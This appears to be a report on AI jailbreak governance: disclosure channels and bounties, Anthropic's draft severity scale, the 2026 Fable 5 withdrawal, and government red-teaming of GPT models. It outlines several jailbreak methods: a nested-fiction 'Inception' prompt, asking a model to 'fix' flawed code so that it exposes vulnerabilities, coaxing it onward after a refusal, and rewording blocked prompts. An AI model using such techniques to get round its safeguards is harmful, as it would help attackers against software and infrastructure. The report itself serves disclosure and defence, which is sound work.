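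The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The 10.6% rate applies only to bans that were appealed. The 42,000 reversals were 0.37% of all bans in that half-year, which is roughly the minimum error rate if each reversal corrected a mistake. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, since a spammer with hundreds of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people also give up or never find the form.

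Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those users didn't appeal. If about 10% were mistakes, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. Separate samples for jailbreaking, fraud and unsupported locations would show which kind of detection is wrong most often.

Banned users have to log in to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Most can still download their data, although the type of violation may limit what they get. Members of an organisation on hold can ask for a review through a separate button.

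No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts, wants every appeal to bring a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. It argues that a public complaint can sometimes get a company's attention when a private appeal doesn't, which favours people with a large audience. A provider has grounds to withhold some details, since telling an attacker that a shared payment card linked their accounts would help them avoid detection next time. The provider could still name the rule it believes the user broke and the approximate dates, which would give an innocent user something to answer without revealing how it linked the accounts.

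## How are new jailbreaks reported, ranked and fixed?

Monitoring can miss an exploit that nobody at the provider has thought of, so providers also rely on outsiders to report what they find. A report has to reach people who can reproduce the jailbreak and judge how urgent it is. The provider then has to fix the weakness, test the fix, and make sure the jailbreak doesn't work on its next model.

### Where to send a jailbreak

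Decades ago, software companies and security researchers settled on a routine for handling flaws. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a few months to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies offer nothing as dependable. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release.

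OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's programme has no closing date and runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live classifiers attached, so they can test the safeguards customers face. Anthropic says rewards in an earlier round went up to $15,000.

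Anthropic's cyber programme, also on HackerOne, has very different terms. Anthropic launched it when Fable 5 returned from suspension in July 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme covers only hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure after the suspension made Anthropic more open here, since the risk from weapons jailbreaks is no smaller.

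Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that users can flag bad replies inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried flagging replies this way, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI provides an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

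| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Until an agreed date |
| OpenAI's bounty | Jailbreaks for weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | NDA on all findings |
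| Google's feedback button | Single bad replies | Any user | No | None |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Problems with its models | Anyone | No | None stated |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks of many companies' models | Registered researchers | By severity and impact | Publishes some findings |
| CERT Coordination Center | Flaws, including those shared by several companies | Anyone | No | Until publication |

Researchers outside the bounties may be better able to report a weapons jailbreak than the table suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these researchers have nowhere safe to report one, but Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks, limited to biological threats.

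### The case for and against secrecy

It is reasonable to keep a dangerous exploit private until the provider has fixed it, but the bounties' NDAs restrict much more than that. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, reply and message. A researcher who signs may never be able to say publicly that a weakness existed or how long it took to fix.

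Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in its systems, asks researchers who find a problem in several AI services to report it to each one. It is unclear whether researchers are allowed under the bounty NDAs to do the same with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies immediately. This seems a reasonable compromise, but even a general description can help a skilled attacker, and someone has to decide how much detail to allow.

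Posting a jailbreak on social media requires no permission and can force a quick response, but it immediately gives attackers the exploit. Strict bounty terms may encourage researchers to post publicly. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that rejected participants would have no recourse and would still have to stay silent. Payment can also cause conflict, and Anthropic forbids researchers in its HackerOne bounty from demanding payment in exchange for disclosing a flaw.

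### Going through a third party

0DIN, a bug bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, rewards people who find jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data in other companies' models. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, software scores the model's reply on a set topic, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak only if the reply scores at least 70%. One test checks for specific technical details, including numbers, so a vague reply earns few points. 0DIN also sells a scanner with more than 400 automated attacks derived from bounties and security research, so it has a commercial reason to collect and publicise jailbreaks.

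The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a chatbot example, covering two jailbreaks that each worked on products from at least seven companies with almost the same wording. In one, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards supposedly don't apply.

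A coordinator can set a publication date that no single company controls, but it can't make companies respond. The centre notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025, 50 days before it published a general description on April 25. It notified X later, 17 days before publication. The centre wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the only statement it lists is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's design. For Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, the entry is "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

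In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent body to go further by grading every jailbreak, warning all affected companies at once and publishing how long each company took to fix it. Companies may resist. Legal scholars have warned that written records of known risks could help people sue a developer for negligence, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report.

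### Reproducing the finding

Staff who receive a report need the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts, which is easy to overlook. If a jailbreak works on average once in 20 tries and the tries are independent, ten tries by staff will all fail about 60% of the time, and they could dismiss a real jailbreak because they couldn't reproduce it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting successes against the number of repeated requests, which would help distinguish jailbreaks that rarely work from those that never do.

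*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government do some of this work. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. Testing other models shows which companies need a warning and whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. Anthropic did the second check on the report from Amazon researchers that preceded Fable's suspension, and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

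### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A provider with many open reports has to decide which to fix first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (information only), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

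Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks it works on | One software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
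| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Months of specialist work, or kept secret by a trusted reporter | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might take great patience to set up but still produce something that even an expert hacker would value. Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

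If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets the initial level. Assessors can raise this level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse combined with another open finding.

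*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A prompt that produces a textbook SQL injection, an old way of attacking a website's database, is rated CJS-0 because any tutorial explains the technique.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, the flaw mentioned at the start, to show why the date matters. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of undefended computers, so the capability gain would be high. If the technique worked only on this flaw, its breadth score would be zero, but the total would still include points for capability gain and for any ease of weaponisation or discoverability. Assessors could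 also raise the level further, since a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so.

Today the same jailbreak with the same answer is rated CJS-0, because scanners already detect the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The other three scores no longer count, even if the exploit is public and works on the first try.

The score of zero makes sense for Log4Shell itself, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is sound. A technique that gets a model to find an old flaw might also get it to find a new one, so assessors have to try the technique on other tasks before they score the jailbreak.

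### Weaknesses of the scale

The scores depend heavily on judgement, and adding them can produce odd rankings. Suppose, for illustration, that every axis runs from 0 to 4:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public prompt, slightly better than existing tools | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| B: secret technique that finds severe unknown flaws | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

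A ranks far above B, although B might do much more damage if it leaked. Assessors could use their discretion to raise B. But if they decided that A had no advantage over existing tools, rather than a slight one, its capability gain would be 0 and it would drop from near the top of the scale to CJS-0. The rating can therefore depend on whether the gain is small or zero, and a provider and a critic are likely to disagree about that.

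*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a single number can hide what each factor contributes. Publishing the four scores next to the level would largely solve this and let readers weigh the factors differently.

Another problem is that the baseline can change. If a rival releases a model that can do the same things, a jailbreak's severity score falls even though no one has fixed it. Two companies with equally capable models could each score their own jailbreaks at zero because the other's model is available, even if attackers could do serious harm with either. The scale measures the extra danger from one jailbreak, so it is a poor guide to the combined danger of all available models.

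Providers also rate jailbreaks of their own products. They like to advertise that their safeguards withstood outside testing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so they have a reason to underrate a jailbreak. The rule that the computed level is a floor stops a provider from overriding the total, but not from choosing low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. They still support the scale, because the bounties currently use criteria that researchers can't read.

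Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak scale with CVSS, the software industry's 0-to-10 score for security flaws. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many also used it to decide what to repair first. The base score doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach through it. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less serious than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests OWASP. OWASP is a software security organisation with its own scoring system for AI flaws, and the author is a founding member of that project.

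CNAS suggests four different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works only in a single message, across a conversation, or throughout a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no axis for depth, which matters more as chatbots become agents.

The CJS scale also covers only hacking. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported that a long conversation had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, which then wrote an 11-page plan to use thousands of fake accounts to discourage Americans from voting. That jailbreak has no CJS level, and neither does one that yields help with a biological weapon. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers eleven categories of hazard and assesses replies for what it calls legitimisation and enablement. But it compares whole systems using single-message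 attacks, so a provider can't use it to decide which report to deal with first.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that another provider had adopted the CJS scale or that Anthropic had revised the July draft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write the scale, but this doesn't commit them to using it.

### Choosing a fix

A more severe jailbreak can justify a more disruptive fix. For the worst jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start on temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't announced deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

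| Fix | Main advantage | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New rule, such as a blocked phrase | Quickest to add | Attackers can reword the prompt |
| Retrained classifier | Can cover variants without changing the model | May block more harmless requests |
| Retrained model | The model itself refuses | Slow, and may change other behaviour |
| Restricted feature or access | Closes off the route or the riskiest users | Legitimate users lose something they need |
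| Withdrawal | Stops every attack on the service | Stops every legitimate use as well |

A rule suits an emergency, or an exploit that people copy word for word, but it can be evaded. In Shen and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, small random changes to a blocked prompt restored most of its success. A retrained classifier is usually a better fix, and it can be ready within a day or so of a confirmed report if the process is largely automatic, as it is at Sangfor.

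To block the technique in the Amazon report, Anthropic chose a new classifier that flagged routine coding more often. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover every variant people might devise. Repeated tries could still get past the classifier, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so these failures may not matter in this case.

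Restricting access can mean checking who the user is. CNAS lists this between repairing the safeguards and shutting off public access, and Anthropic already reserves its less restricted models for approved users. Such checks suit hacking better than most subjects, because security professionals can often prove their occupation. Governments can also strengthen the systems that a jailbroken model might help someone attack.

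Withdrawing the model is the only option that works before anyone understands the jailbreak. But it may push misuse to another model instead of ending it, as Fable's safeguards did in the Zhipu case.

### Retesting on every new model

The provider should test a fix on the original prompts, new variants of them, and a large sample of harmless messages. It should repeat the tests on the original prompts and their variants whenever it changes the model or its classifiers, because what the old model learned doesn't automatically carry over to a new one.

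0DIN does something similar from outside by running its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer) and 11 on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8).

Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable three days after its release, which cut the testing short. Hall expected the number to rise once researchers could write attacks for the new model. The article also promotes 0DIN's scanner and bounty, and a company that sells tests benefits from telling customers that known jailbreaks still work. The downward trend is harder to explain by self-interest, since it makes Anthropic's models look safer.

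The trend has other problems. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be converted into success rates. Researchers had also had longer to find jailbreaks for the older models. If some of the 130 entered the catalogue because they worked on Opus 4.7, a newer model would look better even if it were no harder to break with new jailbreaks. Hall also doesn't explain how serious the 11 were, or how 0DIN counted a blocked request that Opus 4.8 answered instead. The counts are decent evidence that Anthropic has stopped many old techniques from working, but they are weak evidence about new ones.

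A complaint from December 2026 concerns an old technique that Anthropic had supposedly dealt with. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item bylined "newsbot", relays a security researcher's account in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Working with people from the CERT Coordination Center, the researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models. These produced instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, as well as advice on enriching uranium. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both "resolved" after the researcher reported them.

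Shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher retried one of them and found that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. The researcher argues that even the simplest blocklist would have stopped these prompts, and says Anthropic didn't answer emails about it. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly.

The jailbreak is called Inception, which is also the name of one of two jailbreaks that the CERT Coordination Center described in April 2025. If they are the same, Anthropic had known about it for about 21 months. The centre rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which might explain a slow response but not why a jailbreak that still works was labelled "resolved". The fix may have covered only the models on sale at the time, or it may never have worked reliably. Anthropic could settle this by stating which models it tested and when. Nobody else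 can check the claim without the prompts and the model's version.

Another complaint from 2026, *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, alleges 94 days without a response, although it records that HackerOne dismissed both reports. Only authorised reviewers can see its technical findings, so it is weaker evidence than the Inception case. Neither complaint shows how often Anthropic leaves reports unanswered. Outsiders could find that out if the company published how many reports it receives, how quickly it replies, and how many of the jailbreaks it has marked as resolved still fail on its current models.

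## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a jailbreak report?

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The US government had banned foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. Officials imposed the ban after hearing that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers' findings now look minor, but officials couldn't be sure of that at the time, and they already distrusted Anthropic.

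### The release and the first public claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos, the less restricted version, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable's safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of red-teaming, and none found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald.

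Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have "liberated" Fable using several AI agents, which Anthropic denied. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable, which fallback to an older model could explain, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, but his two-sentence post gives no evidence of what the jailbreak produced. Pliny may well have succeeded if any answer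 the model was trained to refuse counts as a jailbreak, but the screenshots are much weaker evidence that Fable gave dangerous help.

The government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers, which Amazon had shared privately. Pliny's claim came in the same week as the order, so the two are easy to confuse. Hall, for example, attributes the shutdown to a "viral" jailbreak.

### What the Amazon researchers did

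Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review the Amazon paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She also said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026).

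By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable did. Finally, they manually turned the output into scripts, in several steps, to test whether the fixes worked.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same request to look for weaknesses in somebody else's software. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to attack a flaw. Moussouris describes only tests of repairs, but such a test can be almost the same as attack code. One way to test a repair is to try the attack and check that it fails, and the same script would succeed on a computer without the repair.

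Since the flaws were either public or planted, the experiment didn't show Fable discovering a serious unknown flaw in real software. It also didn't show Fable combining several flaws into a complete attack, the skill that made Mythos notable.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it doesn't say how many tries each model needed. But Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own.

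These comparisons are good evidence that the results in the paper gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. To find that out, someone would have to try it on harder code, where Fable's abilities exceed those of other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe any such tests.

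### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

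At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Neither outlet describes what the other five found. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

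Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about possible security risks, and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. An administration official said the two sides had already talked for hours that day.

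A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export rules count giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as exporting it, so the restrictions covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

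### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X the next day that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only a demand to remove the model.

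Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One accused it of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

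Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require a review.

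Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an order based on the weakness of the original safeguards. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, or it may have rated the safeguards highly but still considered the model too dangerous to spread. The dates and results of its tests would help to settle this.

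The government also had older grievances. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. More recently, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

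These grievances help explain why the order also covered Mythos. Concern about who Mythos's trusted partners were would be a reason to take it from them, whereas a way around Fable's safeguards is not, because those partners already had permission to use Mythos for security work. The jailbreak report seems to have triggered the order, but it was apparently not the only cause.

The rule cited in the letter also didn't fit the restriction well. The rule concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted all foreign nationals. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

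### The new classifier and the return

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. A June 26 letter let approved organisations use Mythos again and allowed access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

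Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. It also said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

The main technical change was the new classifier described in the previous section, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more routine coding. During the suspension, Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. After Fable's return, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, because defenders do routine coding and debugging every day.

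Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests but didn't publish how many more. Without that number, the 99% figure is hard to judge. A classifier that blocked every request to repair code would stop the Amazon technique 100% of the time, but it would also prevent programmers from using Fable to repair their code.

Anthropic moved closer to Moussouris's position when it later let Fable search for vulnerabilities but not exploit them. Under those rules, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained would no longer count as a jailbreak, though the demonstration attack still might.

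### How severe was the finding?

In its announcement, Anthropic described the Amazon finding but didn't score it on the four criteria of the severity scale it was drafting. The ratings below are the writer's own interpretation of the public accounts.

| Criterion | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | None, or very low |
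| Breadth | The request worked on different pieces of code, but for a limited kind of task | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | A simple request, followed by several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | Private on June 11, but described in the press by June 15 | Low, then high |

If Fable provided no capability gain over the weaker models, the finding rates CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. If Fable was slightly better, for example because it found the flaws more reliably, the other scores count too. The rating would then have risen within days, as everyone learned from press coverage what to ask for.

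Officials had much less evidence on June 12. That evening, Anthropic said it had confirmed the same level of ability in other models, including GPT-5.5. The government had good reason to want to check this itself, since the company was defending its newest product.

### Was a recall justified?

The argument for acting at once is that a technique that fully removed Fable's safeguards would have given the public Mythos's hacking skills. The two share the same underlying model, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test those skills. A successful attack on a bank or power grid could do lasting damage, while a few days without Fable would inconvenience customers. Officials may also have had information that they didn't disclose. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites a Semafor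 report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This adds little to the case because Semafor's sources were anonymous and the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead a company to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Fable's defences didn't depend on blocking every attempt. Anthropic was also monitoring for successful attacks and storing conversations for 30 days to study them.

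Many security professionals objected for a different reason. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Fable and Mythos were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took tools away from defenders while attackers could turn to other models. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon paper when they signed, so their support is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of how serious the finding was.

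The case for caution was strongest in the first hours, when nobody outside Anthropic and Amazon had examined the technique closely. That could justify a short pause while independent testers tried the technique on harder tasks and other models. It is a weaker reason to keep Fable offline for nearly three weeks, especially if the comparison with weaker models held up early on. Uncertainty is also not enough by itself, because the full extent of almost any new jailbreak is unknown when someone first reports it. A workable rule would need a threshold for a pause, such as evidence that the technique works on several dangerous tasks, and a deadline for the tests.

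No such rule existed in June. An executive order signed that month set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part. OpenAI said on June 26 that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

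### Response speed and later claims

The case shows that a provider can withdraw a model much faster than it can fix one and get it approved. Anthropic took the models down less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived and about nine hours after the 90-minute ultimatum. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

Those 18 days include negotiations, government testing and a dispute about Mythos partners, and Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready. The total therefore doesn't show how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, or whether Anthropic's engineers were slower than Sangfor's, who needed 16 to 24 hours for each update.

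The public accounts also don't give the date on which Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so it's unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. The complaint about its attitude has some force if it had the report for two days and did nothing, but a few hours would barely have been enough time to reproduce the finding. A single case, especially one that involved a call from the Treasury, also can't show how quickly Anthropic deals with ordinary reports.

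Soon after Fable returned, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported on July 4 that a security researcher, Vitto Rivabella, had described another successful jailbreak in a post on X. The outlet attributed the story to online rumours, so it is weak evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous help. 0DIN's finding that 11 older jailbreaks worked on Fable dates from the three days before the suspension, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier performs.

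Findings about Fable 5 also may not hold for its successors, such as Fable 5.1, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now offers.

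## What can outsiders check about attacks and defences?

Most of the evidence in the dispute over Fable 5 was private, but outsiders can still attack a chatbot themselves or read what its provider discloses voluntarily or because the law requires it. Neither method shows how often people attack a chatbot in practice or how many of those attacks succeed.

### Six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards

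The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models, often with help from the companies that make them. In December 2025, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify the final fix. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak confirmed in a separate campaign by outside testers. That is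 encouraging, but it doesn't show that the launch version would have stopped AISI's jailbreak.

The next model went through several rounds of testing, in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

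OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after repairs. The final 0% covers one attack that OpenAI already knew about, so it is compatible with AISI's expectation that new attacks would follow.

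### What a number of hours measures

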